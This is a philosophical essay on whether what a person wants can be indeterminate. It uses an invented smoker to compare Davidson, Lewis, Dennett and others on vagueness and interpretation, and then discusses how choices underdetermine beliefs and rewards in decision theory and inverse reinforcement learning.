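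Davidson thinks that some indeterminacy remains even with charity. In one of his examples, a tidier version of the rabbit case, an interpreter takes "Rome" to refer to the area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" to apply to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. "Rome is a city in Italy" is still true, and if the interpreter makes matching changes everywhere else, no evidence will conflict with the interpretation.

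Davidson's other example goes further. A woman calls emeralds blue. She may mean green by "blue" and be right about emeralds, or mean blue and be wrong about them. Davidson holds that an interpreter may choose either reading, as long as the interpreter sticks to it. Her sentence "That emerald is blue" is then true on one interpretation and false on the other.

Something similar could happen with a desire. When Mara says "I want to stop", she might mean "stop" in the usual sense, or she might mean smoking only on certain evenings, in which case she has already done what she says she wants. Her family would normally ask her which she means, but her answer would be another sentence to interpret, and if Davidson is right, there may be cases that no number of answers would settle.

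### The analogy with measurement

Davidson does not think this kind of indeterminacy makes people's attitudes any less real. To explain why, he compares interpretation to measurement, in passages that *A Defense of Derangement* (Pietroski 1994) quotes and defends. Suppose the numbers 1, 2 and 3 capture how Mara values three evenings: smoking alone at home, smoking with friends, and seeing friends without smoking. Davidson points out that −17, −2 and 13, which are the same numbers multiplied by 15 minus 32, would do just as well.

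The evenings are still in the same order, and the middle one is still halfway between the other two. The new scale also ranks gambles the same way. For example, an even chance of the worst or the best evening is worth (1 + 3) / 2 = 2 on the old scale and (−17 + 13) / 2 = −2 on the new one, which is the value of the middle evening on each scale. The negative numbers don't mean that Mara dislikes anything, because the zero is arbitrary.

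Davidson claims that an interpreter's sentences capture a speaker's thoughts much as numbers capture temperatures, so there can be several equally good ways of doing it. We convert Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32. Water freezes at 0 on one scale and 32 on the other, and nobody thinks this makes temperature unreal. Davies (1999) makes a similar comparison with weight in *Davidson, indeterminacy, and measurement*. When we say that something weighs 10 grams, we don't mean that the number 10 has any causal influence on it. On the measurement view, the proposition we use to report someone's belief has no causal influence on her either.

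Davidson therefore disagrees with Quine, who concluded that there are no facts about what people mean. Pietroski points out that although there is no fact about whether Fahrenheit or Celsius is the correct scale, it doesn't follow that there is no fact about how hot the water is. He uses this against an argument that Dorit Bar-On and Mark Risjord had discussed, which says that if interpretation is indeterminate, there is no fact about which language a person speaks, and so there are no languages at all. Pietroski answers that we could correctly say the same person speaks either of two languages, since both would describe a single ability.

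Many critics find the analogy too comforting. Some argue that the everyday examples of measurement don't capture indeterminacy about which language a person speaks. Others argue that if Davidson's account were right, people would have no mental states at all. The second worry seems exaggerated, but the analogy has a weak point. Fahrenheit and Celsius never conflict, because a formula converts one into the other. *On the nature of meaning and its indeterminacy* (1995) separates indeterminacy about reference from indeterminacy about truth, and considers whether both have a counterpart in measurement. The Rome case plainly does, since "100 miles south" works as a conversion formula. The emerald case is harder, because the woman has a false belief on one interpretation and not on the other.

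Measurement also has no counterpart to the judgement that someone is being reasonable. A chemist can measure a beaker's temperature without any view about how the beaker ought to behave, but an interpreter who relies on charity needs a view about what it is rational to believe and want. *Measuring the Mental*, which defends the analogy, accepts something close to this, since it concludes that the indeterminacy of meaning rests largely on the indeterminacy of rationality.

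### Mild and serious rivals

Indeterminacy is mild and harmless when the rival interpretations restate the same facts in different terms and agree about what the person wants, but it is serious when they disagree about what she wants.

The two sets of numbers for Mara's evenings are mild rivals. On both, she would most like to see her friends without smoking, so a friend who wanted to please her would do the same thing whichever set he used. Multiplying by −15 instead of 15 would reverse the order and describe someone who most likes to smoke alone at home. That would be a serious rival, but it could fit Mara's behaviour only if she always chose what she liked least. Charity is meant to exclude this sort of interpretation, which comes up again with the theorems about rewards.

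The two descriptions of Mara from the beginning, one about craving and one about pleasing her family, are also serious rivals, because no formula turns a wish to give up cigarettes into a wish to go on smoking them. The two meanings of "stop" would produce serious rivals too, though the difference between them looks at first like a quibble about a word.

Quine's rabbit example and Davidson's temperature example don't show that serious rival accounts of a mind ever fit equally well. David Lewis and Daniel Dennett both considered whether they do, and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

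### Lewis's constraints

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the state of every particle in his body, his whole physical history, and how he would have moved in other circumstances. We know nothing yet about his mind. Lewis asks what Karl believes, wants and means. He is asking how far the physical facts determine the mental ones, not how we could find out what the mental ones are. His interpreter has far more evidence than Quine's linguist, since she also knows the physical state of Karl's brain.

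Lewis proposes six constraints on the answer, all of which he takes from common sense. Two of them do most of the work for desires:

- **Charity.** Karl should believe and want what he ought to, by our lights, with allowances for the life he has had. More exactly, some shared way of learning from evidence should lead roughly to our beliefs given our evidence, and roughly to Karl's given his. Some shared set of basic values should likewise lead to our desires given our beliefs, and to Karl's given his. The match is only rough because upbringing makes a difference. Karl may or may not have learned to like raw eel.
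- **Rationalization.** Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis hopes to state this in terms of decision theory, so that whatever Karl does has the highest expected utility of the things he could have done, or ties for the highest.

The other four concern language. Karl should normally try to say only what is true, and his beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say. The meanings of his sentences should follow from a finite and fairly simple set of rules, and his attitudes should be the same whether we express them in his words or in ours. Lewis thinks a further principle should connect what Karl says with what he wants, but admits he doesn't quite see how to state it. Mara's case could depend on that principle, since much of the evidence that she wants to stop is that she says she does.

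The constraints favour different descriptions of Mara. Rationalization favours the description on which she likes smoking on four kinds of evening, because it makes each cigarette a sensible choice. On the craving description, she repeatedly does something other than what she most wants. But truthfulness favours the craving description, because on the other one she has deceived her family for years. Charity about desires probably favours the craving description too, since most of us think a smoker has good reason to stop.

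Lewis accepts that this can lead to indeterminacy. When no interpretation meets all the constraints perfectly, there may be many different ways to compromise between them. His example is a compulsive thief with confused desires, whose position is much like Mara's.

Lewis doesn't accept that two interpretations could both fit all the constraints perfectly and still differ on what Karl believes or wants. If someone proved that the known constraints allowed this, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints.

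There is some sense in this, because Lewis thinks that common sense supplies the constraints, and he admits that he may have missed some. If everyone can see that one of two solutions is absurd, then whatever makes it absurd is probably a constraint that he left off the list. He later added one for this sort of reason. Hilary Putnam had argued that we can reassign the reference of every word in a language while keeping all its sentences true. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis answered that words refer to the more natural of the candidates, so that "green" means green and not "green until a certain date and blue afterwards". But if two accounts of Mara both met every constraint on his list and neither seemed absurd, his defence would be much weaker, because the only reason to believe in a missing constraint would be that his view requires one.

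In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) revises his view and holds that the correct interpretation of Karl is the one that follows from the best scheme for interpreting Karl's kind, usually human beings in general. He compares Karl to a defective pocket calculator. A certain state of its circuits counts as storing a particular number because that is what the state does in other machines of the same model. In the same way, if Mara's brain on a Friday evening is in a state that works as a craving in nearly everyone else, then that state is a craving in her. This could decide between interpretations that fit her own behaviour equally well, provided that human brains are similar enough for the comparison to make sense.

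Lewis also concedes that several schemes might tie for best and still conflict. Karl's attitudes would then be indeterminate wherever those schemes conflict. Lewis suggests that we could credit Karl only with the attitudes that all the best schemes assign, or, "more daringly", with every attitude that any of them assigns. If Mara's two descriptions tied, the first option would let us say that she would rather not smoke on the six evenings when she refrains, since both descriptions agree on that, but we couldn't say whether she wants to stop. Under the second, we would say that she wants to give up cigarettes altogether and also wants to go on smoking with her friends.

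### Dennett's two patterns

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, calls Davidson's temperature analogy flawed and offers one that leaves room for serious rivals. He prints six pictures of 900 dots each. The same process produced them all, repeatedly printing ten black dots and then ten white ones, but with different amounts of random error. Describing a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Describing it as "alternating blocks of ten, except for these dots" usually takes fewer, and for many purposes "alternating blocks with 25 per cent noise" is enough. Dennett says that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list. But more than one description may be shorter, and they may differ about which dots belong to the pattern and which are noise.

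He thinks that beliefs and desires are patterns of this sort in what people do. Suppose Brown and Jones both predict the behaviour of a woman called Ella from what they think she believes and wants. Their interpretations are broadly alike but differ in places, so they sometimes make different predictions. Each makes 100 yes-or-no predictions. They agree and are right 70 times, agree and are wrong 10 times, and disagree 20 times, with each right in half of those cases. Each is therefore right 80 times. If there is also no pattern in who is right when they disagree, neither can use his failures to improve his account.

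In Dennett's most dramatic case, Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. Dennett argues that even if she does, her suicide isn't decisive evidence for Brown's interpretation. Jones can attribute his failed prediction to noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether Ella would order the steak or the lobster. Someone who had studied her brain closely enough might have predicted the suicide, but only by replacing talk of beliefs and desires with a much more detailed and cumbersome kind of description. Dennett concludes that no deeper fact could show one interpretation to be the truth about Ella's mind. He adds that an interpretation can still be plainly wrong, for example if defending it means claiming that she mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates.

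In a footnote he gives a case that is closer to Mara's. Two people agree exactly about what a machine will do, and both think it sometimes makes errors, but they disagree about which of its actions are the errors. He holds that there is no answer as to which machine it really is. Mara's friends could be in the same position. They all know which evenings she will smoke. On the craving description, the cigarettes are the errors, while on the other she is doing just what she wants and nobody should take her talk of stopping at face value.

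Dennett accepts that in many cases one interpretation will eventually do better than the other, and claims only that this need not always happen. He also says that his claim holds only if Fodor is wrong to think that beliefs are sentence-like structures in the brain, because such structures would be the deeper fact that decides between the interpretations. Since Ella is invented, Lewis could repeat that nobody has produced a convincing example.

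Lewis and Dennett disagree less than they seem to, though. Brown and Jones both make mistakes, so neither has the perfect solution that Lewis says could not have a rival, and Lewis already accepts that imperfect solutions can tie. They disagree mostly about whether facts about the brain can break such a tie. Lewis counts these facts among those that determine what someone wants. Dennett agrees that they would improve our predictions, but doesn't think they would show which interpretation was correct.

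### Knowing one's own mind

Mara could object that she doesn't need an interpreter, because she already knows what she wants. John Searle, Simon Blackburn and Hans-Johann Glock have all made a similar objection to Quine. They argue that people know what they themselves mean and believe without having to find out the way a translator does. If translation is indeterminate, it is indeterminate for a speaker's own language too, and then she has nothing definite to know. But a woman who says "rabbit" surely knows that she means rabbits and not undetached parts of them, so they conclude that Quine's argument must have gone wrong somewhere.

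A defender of Quine can answer that asking her doesn't help. If she says "I mean rabbits, not rabbit-parts", a translator with an odd enough dictionary can translate that sentence too and make it true, as Quine did with "is the same as". This is a fair reply to someone who offers her statement as evidence. But the objectors think she knows what she means without evidence about her own speech, so insisting that only public behaviour counts assumes what they deny. According to Ludwig, Davidson took an outsider's point of view because he thought language was essentially public. That reason is more plausible for what her words mean than for what she wants.

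Davidson can also reply that mild rivals don't reduce what a person knows. Someone who knows that the water is at 0 degrees Celsius doesn't know any less because other people use Fahrenheit. This seems right, but it doesn't help with serious rivals, where the two interpretations disagree about what she claims to know.

Dennett's account suggests a different reply. He and Paul Churchland think that the state of a person's brain is far more complicated than any sentence, and that putting it into words makes it look more definite than it is. "I want to stop" sounds like a report of one clear state because it is one short sentence. If they are right, Mara's ability to say what she wants without hesitating is poor evidence that she has a definite desire.

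The objection is very persuasive for words like "rabbit", because nobody seriously wonders what she herself means by them. It is less persuasive for desires, because people often wonder what they want and sometimes find they were wrong. Mara's experience can still rule out a good deal. If she talked of stopping only to please her family, she would presumably know she was putting on an act, and she wouldn't mind having smoked on Friday as long as nobody found out. If she does mind, that description is wrong as it stands. A defender would have to say that she minds letting her family down, not the smoking itself. Mara may wake up on Saturday feeling wretched and unable to say which she minds, but her inability to say doesn't show whether there is an answer.

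## How to tell the two kinds of indeterminacy apart

We can't tell from Mara's puzzlement on Saturday morning which kind of indeterminacy she has, or whether she has either. An honest person might shrug in the same way at a borderline desire, two equally good accounts of herself, or a plain fact she hasn't faced. To separate the two kinds, it helps to imagine changing the case and see whether the indeterminacy remains, and then to look at what the possible answers have in common.

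### Removing the blur, then removing the rivals

Each of Mara's dispositions is already reliable. She is a borderline case because they point one way on six kinds of evening and the other way on four. To make her dispositions all-or-nothing, we would have to suppose that she refrains on all ten, turns down every cigarette, and says with feeling that she wants to be done with smoking. She would then fully fit the stereotype of wanting to stop, so she would no longer be a borderline case.

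Two rival accounts of the tidied Mara could remain. On one, she wants to be rid of cigarettes. On the other, she would happily smoke, but she refrains everywhere and talks as she does to please her family. A strict dispositionalist will object that a woman with every disposition in the stereotype simply wants to stop. But if anything about Mara is still indeterminate, it isn't because she only partly fits the attitude.

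Words give a cleaner example. *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy* (Nimtz 2005) sets out a general method that pairs every object with exactly one other, its proxy. Davidson's Rome case is one instance. Another pairing matches each physical object with the rest of the universe. "Mara" then refers to the whole universe apart from Mara, and "smokes" applies to anything that is the whole universe apart from a smoker. As with Rome, names and predicates change together, so "Mara smokes" is still true in exactly the situations in which Mara smokes. The method works as well for a precise predicate like "weighs exactly 60 kilograms" as for a vague one like "tall".

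Rival assignments of meaning can each be perfectly precise. In *Vagueness and Second-Level Indeterminacy*, the philosopher Matti Eklund points out that the assignments Quine counted as acceptable may differ radically, but that Quine required each one to make every sentence either true or false. Whether such rivals exist is a separate question. Nimtz argues that speakers' behaviour rules out all but a few unusual proxies, because people tie many of their utterances to particular parts of the scene in front of them.

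The opposite experiment is to fix one account of a person and see what is still unsettled. If we stipulate the craving account of Mara, that settles which account to use, and she wants to stop. Her brother, however, fits the stereotype of wanting to stop to degree 0.65, and usage permits any cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7. He is still a borderline case even if everyone agrees about what his words mean, what he believes about his lungs, and which of his cigarettes were lapses.

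Eklund (2008), in *Deconstructing Ontological Vagueness*, makes the corresponding point about language. Quine's indeterminacy is between whole theories of what a speaker means, which assign different meanings to the same word, whereas vagueness has to appear within each theory. A linguist who has settled on "rabbit" as the translation of "gavagai" must still record that the word has borderline cases, perhaps because speakers hesitate over an unborn rabbit. A theory on which "gavagai" was as precise as "prime number" would be wrong about the language. If Quine is right, even "prime number" has rival translations, but there is still a difference between precise words and vague ones.

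### What the possible answers have in common

Eklund (2013), in *Metaphysical Vagueness and Metaphysical Indeterminacy*, argues that we can usually trace the vagueness of a sentence to one expression in it, as we can trace the vagueness of "has few children for an academic" to "few". He contrasts this with the supposed indeterminacy in quantum physics over whether an electron passed through one slit or another, which we cannot trace to the electron or to the slits.

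Something similar holds for attitudes. It can be unclear whether Mara's brother wants to stop smoking even when he clearly believes cigarettes are expensive and wants to see his friends. Moving from the craving account of Mara to the family-pleasing one changes far more, including what she wants on a Friday, what she is trying to do when she talks to her mother, and what she regrets afterwards. We have to make these changes together, or the new account won't fit what she does.

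In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, Hartry Field uses a simple case from Robert Brandom in which the choices are linked. An isolated community of English speakers develops the theory of complex numbers. We call the two square roots of −1 "i" and "−i", but they call them "/" and "\\". The two roots are structurally identical, since swapping them throughout any mathematical sentence leaves its truth value unchanged. So nothing favours translating "/" as "i" over translating it as "−i". But the community holds that / and \\ are different numbers, so a translator who matches "/" with "i" has to match "\\" with "−i".

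This is a rule of thumb, because vagueness can also spread. If it is unclear whether the brother wants to stop, it may also be unclear whether he hopes the new clinic will help him.

A firmer test is whether the candidates agree about clear cases. If they don't, the indeterminacy isn't ordinary vagueness. Every permitted cut-off for "wants to stop" includes a smoker who fits to degree 0.9 and excludes one who fits to degree 0.1. Rival interpretations can disagree even about clear cases. On the proxy scheme, for example, "smokes" applies to no smokers.

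Agreement about clear cases is weaker evidence. Field points out that people before Newton did not distinguish mass from weight, and their term "heavier than" suited both. For two sacks in the same market, the one with more mass also weighed more. But a 30-kilogram rock on the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, weighs only half as much as a 10-kilogram rock on Earth, although it has three times the mass. Field concludes that there is no fact about whether the Moon rock is heavier in the old sense. Yet mass and weight are distinct quantities, not nearby cutoffs on one scale.

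We can check for that by looking for a series of small changes that leads from a clear case to its opposite. Schwitzgebel's slow forgetting of a surname is such a series. No such series leads from i to −i, because −1 has no other square roots. A mixed account of Mara, on which she gives in to a craving on three kinds of evening and smokes by choice on the fourth, would be another definite account rather than an intermediate case, and it would have to fit her as well as the others do.

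Vagueness also blurs the edge of the borderline zone itself, and Eklund thinks that nothing else does this in the same way. His contrasting example is "nice", an invented word he borrows from Kit Fine. Whole numbers below 13 are not nice, those above 15 are, and the definition doesn't cover 13, 14 or 15, so there is no doubt about which numbers are undecided. Eklund admits that some vague phrases behave like this too. For example, there might be only one number of children that is a borderline case of "few for an academic". He answers that "few" produces long series with blurred edges in other uses, such as whether a heap of sand contains few grains.

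Attitudes raise a further difficulty for this test. Two accounts of Mara tie only if they meet standards such as charity equally well, and it can be vague how well an account meets them. It might therefore be unclear whether the two accounts tie. The boundary of interpretation-based indeterminacy would then be vague too, although the accounts would still contradict each other just as sharply.

### Each kind without the other

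Mara's brother is a borderline case even after everyone has agreed on a single account of him, so vagueness-based indeterminacy doesn't entail the interpretation-based kind. The entailment also fails in the other direction. Observers of Dennett's machine agree exactly about what it will do but disagree about which of its actions are errors, even though each observer can have a complete and precise list of the errors.

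Both kinds can also occur together. Suppose two accounts of a third smoker, Nora, tie. On the first, cravings excuse some of her cigarettes and she fits the stereotype of wanting to stop to degree 0.6, so she is a borderline case. On the second, she smokes by choice, nothing excuses the cigarettes, and she fits to degree 0.1, so she clearly doesn't want to stop. We have no grounds for choosing between the accounts, and choosing the first would still leave her borderline.

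| | One account is best | Rival accounts tie |
|---|---|---|
| No borderline fit | A contented non-smoker who turns down every cigarette and clearly doesn't want to start | Dennett's machine, with two exact but conflicting lists of its errors |
| Borderline fit | Mara's brother, who fits "wants to stop" to degree 0.65 | Nora, who is borderline on one account and clearly doesn't want to stop on the other |

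The examples in the right-hand column help explain a remark of Davidson's that Pietroski quotes. Davidson denies that indeterminacy of interpretation makes a speaker's states of mind "vague or unreal". He says that thinking so is like mistaking the difference between being a yard long and being 36 inches long for a difference in the yardstick itself. He is right about "vague", since two definite accounts can be equally good without either describing a borderline case. "Unreal" is harder to dismiss when the accounts conflict, because wanting to stop and not wanting to stop are not the same desire in the way that a yard and 36 inches are the same length.

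### The case for a single phenomenon

Field nevertheless calls ordinary vagueness a special case of indeterminacy, and there is a good argument for treating the two alike. An interpretation is admissible if nothing rules it out. The supervaluationist's rule for sharpenings then applies to all admissible interpretations. A statement is determinately true if it is true on every one of them, and indeterminate if it is true on only some. The admissible interpretations are the permitted cut-offs in the case of Mara's brother and the two accounts in Mara's own case. "Mara wants to stop" is true on one account and false on the other, so it is indeterminate. Lewis's more cautious proposal, to credit Karl only with the attitudes that all the best schemes assign, applies this rule to a whole mind.

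The two kinds may also have the same source. Eklund's *Being Metaphysically Unsettled* (2011) discusses a passage in which Lewis calls vagueness "semantic indecision". Many tracts of land with slightly different borders could be the Australian outback, and nobody has chosen one as the referent of the word. Quine's rabbit example fits this description fairly well, since nothing speakers do selects whole rabbits over their undetached parts.

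Vann McGee, who has defended a version of this approach to vagueness with Brian McLaughlin, brings the two even closer. *Inscrutability and its Discontents* (McGee 2005) argues that Quine's arguments and Peter Unger's "problem of the many" both show that reference is inscrutable. In Unger's problem, an object such as a cloud has thousands of collections of droplets, each differing from the next by a droplet at the edge, that are equally good candidates for being the cloud. The cloud's blurred border and the thousands of rival referents for "that cloud" look like the same fact.

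The shared treatment also helps answer the objection that a speaker knows she means rabbits by "rabbit". Field answers that an interpretation which changes what a word stands for also changes what "refers" applies to. On one interpretation, "i" stands for one square root of −1 and "refers" links the word to that root. The other interpretation switches both to the other root. So "The word 'i' refers to i" is true on every admissible interpretation. McGee says much the same about "rabbit", and the answer also works for a vague word such as "rich".

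The machinery is useful, but it works on two very different collections of interpretations. Sharpenings must preserve the clear cases and the logical links between unclear ones. Mara's brother fits "wants to stop" better than she does, so any cut-off that includes her must include him too. Rival interpretations don't have to preserve any particular link like this. One of them could attribute the desire to stop to Mara but not to her brother, provided that it adjusted his other beliefs and desires enough to explain what he does.

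*The Inscrutability of Reference* (Williams 2005) shows that if both sorts of interpretation go into one collection, "someone is definitely bald" comes out false. Suppose Tom has no hair and Dick has plenty. Now reinterpret English so that "Tom" refers to Dick, "Dick" refers to Tom, and "bald" applies to Dick but not to Tom. "Tom is bald" is still true, but "bald" no longer applies to the man with no hair. A swap like this can exclude anyone, so there is nobody "bald" applies to on every interpretation, as the sentence requires.

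That would be awkward for many philosophers of vagueness. They accept, as a matter of logic, that there is a sharp line between the bald and the rest. They say this sounds absurd because we hear it as the false claim that there is a sharp line between the *definitely* bald and the *definitely* not bald. This explanation makes little sense if nobody is definitely bald. Williams doesn't think the problem is decisive, because it depends on disputed views about vague language and the role of "definitely".

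A defender of the unified view could avoid the problem by keeping two collections, a small one in which only the cut-offs vary and a large one in which anything may vary if something else makes up for it. This seems sensible, but the defender would be conceding that there are two phenomena to which the same rule applies.

The rule also doesn't explain what makes an interpretation admissible. Field finds the usual explanation circular. On that explanation, an interpretation is admissible if it is the correct one or if there is no determinate fact about whether it is correct, and nobody can apply this without already understanding "no determinate fact". The two kinds of indeterminacy differ in what makes several interpretations admissible. For Mara's brother, the ordinary use of "wants" leaves several cut-offs open. If Mara's accounts tie, everything that bears on her mind, not just the use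 of a word, leaves the choice between them open.

Philosophers also designed the theory mainly for language, and it is less clear how well it handles beliefs. Weatherson (2003), in *Many Many Problems*, reports that McGee and McLaughlin themselves think it cannot yet account for beliefs about a particular thing with blurred edges, such as a cloud. They see this as a reason to do more research rather than give up the theory.

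### Hidden boundaries and hidden desires

Some philosophers would say that there is a fact of the matter in all these cases. In the case of Mara's brother, an epistemicist would say that "wants to stop" has an exact cut-off, though we can't know where it is. In Mara's case, a realist about desires can hold that one of the two accounts is true even if nothing she ever does will show which. Mara might have the desire to stop all week but be unable to access it on Friday evening, like the stored but hard-to-retrieve name that Moore and Botterill describe.

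The same short argument seems to support both positions. Field calls it "Williamson's puzzle", after the epistemicist Timothy Williamson. Applied to Mara, it goes like this:

1. Either Mara wants to stop or she doesn't.
2. If she wants to stop, it is a determinate fact that she does, and if she doesn't, it is a determinate fact that she doesn't.
3. So there is a determinate fact about whether she wants to stop.

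The argument doesn't mention borderline cases. If it works for her brother, it works for Mara too, no matter how many accounts of her are tied. Field notes that the argument would also prove that there is an objective fact about whether chocolate or coffee ice cream is better. He assumes that an epistemicist must likewise accept a hidden fact about whether people before Newton were talking about mass or weight, and he finds this "beyond belief".

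He complains that epistemicists lose the distinction between facts that nobody can discover and questions that have no factual answer. Physicists have needed it. Lorentz and Einstein agreed that nobody could verify whether two distant events happened at the same time in an absolute sense, but Lorentz thought there was a fact about it and Einstein didn't. Someone can reject the conclusion about Mara by refusing to assert the first premise when a question may have no determinate answer, or by accepting that premise and denying the second, which says that if Mara wants to stop, it is a determinate fact that she does.

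So anyone who believes in hidden cut-offs because of this argument should also believe that there is a hidden answer about Mara, but someone who believes in them for other reasons need not. Each smoker in a long row fits the stereotype slightly less well than the one before, so a cut-off could fall at one of these differences, and its position could depend in some complicated way on how people use the word "wants". An exact tie has no comparable difference that could settle the answer. If "/" did mean i rather than −i, nothing about the community or the numbers would explain why. Eklund gives this some support when he says that vagueness may well have the same kind of explanation everywhere, but that the supposed cases of indeterminacy in general are too varied to share one.

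Realism about desires also doesn't commit anyone to hidden cut-offs. A realist who thinks desires are brain states can expect neuroscientists to find out which account of Mara is true, so she doesn't have to believe in facts that nobody could know. She can also accept borderline cases of wanting to stop, because it may be vague how much a state has to influence someone before it counts as a desire. Suppose a scan found a stored wish to give up cigarettes that was active on some of Mara's evenings but not others. The realist could then reject the family-pleasing account, but the epistemicist still wouldn't know whether the wish was active often enough for Mara to count as wanting to stop.

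## What choices leave open even when the agent is rational

A brain scan might settle which account of Mara is true, but economists and computer scientists usually have only people's choices as evidence. They have worked out in some detail how much those choices leave open, even on the very generous assumption that a person always does what is best given her own beliefs and desires. Under that assumption, it is still often impossible to separate what she wants from what she believes.

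### A pound if it rains

Suppose a woman is indifferent between a ticket that pays one pound if it rains tomorrow and a ticket that pays one pound if it stays dry. At least two explanations fit her indifference. The obvious one is that she gives rain a probability of 0.5 and values the pound equally in either weather. The other is that she gives rain a probability of only 0.25 but values the pound three times as much when it rains, perhaps because she will need the bus. In that case the rain ticket is worth 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 to her and the dry ticket is worth 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, so she is still indifferent.

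Offering her more bets on the weather won't show which explanation is right, because every such bet has the same value under both. To value a bet, she multiplies the probability of each kind of weather by the utility of what she would get in it, and adds the results. Moving from the obvious explanation to the odd one halves the probability of rain, which we can offset by doubling the utility of money in the rain. It also multiplies the probability of dry weather by 1.5, which we can offset by dividing the utility of money in the dry by 1.5. Money is then worth three times as much in the rain as in the dry, and every product is unchanged.

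Leonard Savage's theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) solves this problem only if we assume that a prize has the same utility whatever the state of the world. Under that assumption, if a person's preferences obey Savage's axioms, exactly one set of probabilities fits them, along with a utility function that is fixed except for its zero and its unit. But the axioms don't guarantee that the assumption is true. They require the woman to rank prizes in the same order in both kinds of weather, and she does, since she prefers two pounds to one whether or not it rains. If she really gives rain a probability of 0.25, Savage's method still assigns her 0.5.

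We could check the weather records instead. Economists often do something similar when they assume "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. The woman's choices alone can't settle what she believes, so the assumption settles it by what would be reasonable for her to believe, much as Davidson's principle of charity does.

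In his later work, Davidson used a different theory, which Richard Jeffrey devised and Ethan Bolker made mathematically rigorous. In it, a person ranks propositions by how much she would welcome the news that they are true. "It rains and I get a pound" can be more welcome than "it stays dry and I get a pound", so the theory doesn't need Savage's assumption. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities.

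Even her whole ranking doesn't fix her probabilities and desirabilities. If something certain to be true has desirability 0, and probabilities P and desirabilities V fit the ranking, then so do P × (1 + cV) and V / (1 + cV), for any number c that keeps 1 + cV positive for every proposition. Suppose Mara has applied to a clinic and gives herself a probability of 0.5 of getting a place. A place has a desirability of 1 and a refusal −1. With c = 0.5, the probability of a place becomes 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 and its desirability 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67. A refusal now has a probability of 0.25 and a desirability of −2. We therefore can't tell from her ranking whether Mara thinks her chances are even, or is fairly optimistic but would take a refusal harder.

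This is less freedom than in the case of the tickets. If two propositions are equally desirable, the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same number, so it can't change which of them she thinks more likely. If there is no limit to how good or how bad things could be for her, c has to be 0, because any other value would make 1 + cV negative somewhere, and so her probabilities are unique. If her desires do have limits, it is hard to see an even chance and a chance of three in four as the same belief on two scales, though Davidson could point out that a formula converts each account into the other, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

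### Different surroundings

Mara's decision about tonight may also affect tomorrow. Researchers represent such choices with a Markov decision process, which adds transition probabilities and a discount factor to the states, actions and rewards introduced earlier. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action in the present state. The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. The environment is everything in the process except the reward.

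Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the reasons why behaviour may not determine a reward into two groups. One group, which they call representational, includes changes to the zero or the unit of the reward scale. These changes are as harmless as in Davidson's comparison with temperature, because the agent behaves the same way in every possible environment. The group also includes a stranger case, in which every state has the same reward. Every policy is then optimal, so no experiment can rule out that an agent has no preferences and only happens to act as if it had some.

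They call the other group experimental, meaning that two rewards explain what the agent does in one environment but would lead it to act differently in another. For example, a psychologist who can't tell why a mouse turns left can rebuild the maze and see where it goes. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can impose any transition probabilities needs only a few environments to remove all the experimental ambiguity. If she has to choose from a fixed list, she can get close to the best possible result by picking whichever environment will be most informative next. Amin and Singh assume that the agent acts optimally in each environment and that rewards depend only on the state it reaches.

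### Moving rewards through time

The most important kind of experimental ambiguity comes from what Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell called reward shaping. Take any reward r(s,a) for action a in state s, and choose any function h that assigns a number to each state. Now add the discounted expected value of h in the next state, and subtract its value in the present state:

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + β × (expected h of the next state) − h(s)

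Here β is the discount factor. The agent's policy stays the same whatever h we choose. The amount we add for reaching a state at one step cancels with the amount we subtract at the next, so over a whole future only −h of the starting state remains. This term is the same for every policy, so it doesn't change how the policies rank.

On one kind of evening when Mara refrains, smoking would give her a cough the next morning. On the cough account, she would enjoy the cigarette but hate the cough. We can construct a rival account by setting h to −8 for a morning with a cough and 0 for everything else, with a discount factor of 0.5. Shaping then adds 0.5 × (−8) = −4 to the reward for smoking and removes the −8 from the morning. On the resulting tonight-only account, she dislikes the cigarette and doesn't mind the cough.

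| | Cough account | Tonight-only account |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for smoking tonight | 3 | −1 |
| Reward for refraining tonight | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for a morning with a cough | −8 | 0 |
| Total for smoking | 3 + 0.5 × (−8) = −1 | −1 + 0.5 × 0 = −1 |
| Total for smoking once a lozenge prevents the cough | 3 | −1 |

Refraining is worth 0 on both accounts and smoking −1, so she refrains. As long as smoking causes a cough, we predict the same choice from either account. Suppose a chemist starts selling a lozenge that prevents the cough. On the cough account, smoking is now worth 3, and Mara will take it up on these evenings too. On the tonight-only account, smoking is still worth −1, and she will still refrain. A friend who had inferred the tonight-only account might give her the lozenges as a present, believing them harmless.

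The tonight-only account goes wrong because it builds the expected cough into the reward for smoking, and that reward stays the same even when a cough is no longer expected. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that the original version of shaping avoids this by making the reward depend on the state that follows. Smoking would then have a reward of −1 if a cough follows and 3 if it doesn't. In effect, Mara receives the penalty for the cough at bedtime instead of at breakfast. If the discount factor is fixed, no lozenge or other change of environment can distinguish the revised account from the cough account, because the same actions are optimal under both in every environment.

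How much new environments can reveal depends on what we allow rewards to depend on. Amin and Singh's result is so favourable partly because a reward that depends only on the state reached leaves no room for this kind of shaping. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let rewards depend on the next state as well, and report that this reveals important structure that earlier analyses missed. It isn't clear that human wants fit the narrower format, since people often care about how they got somewhere as well as where they ended up.

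### Too many unknowns

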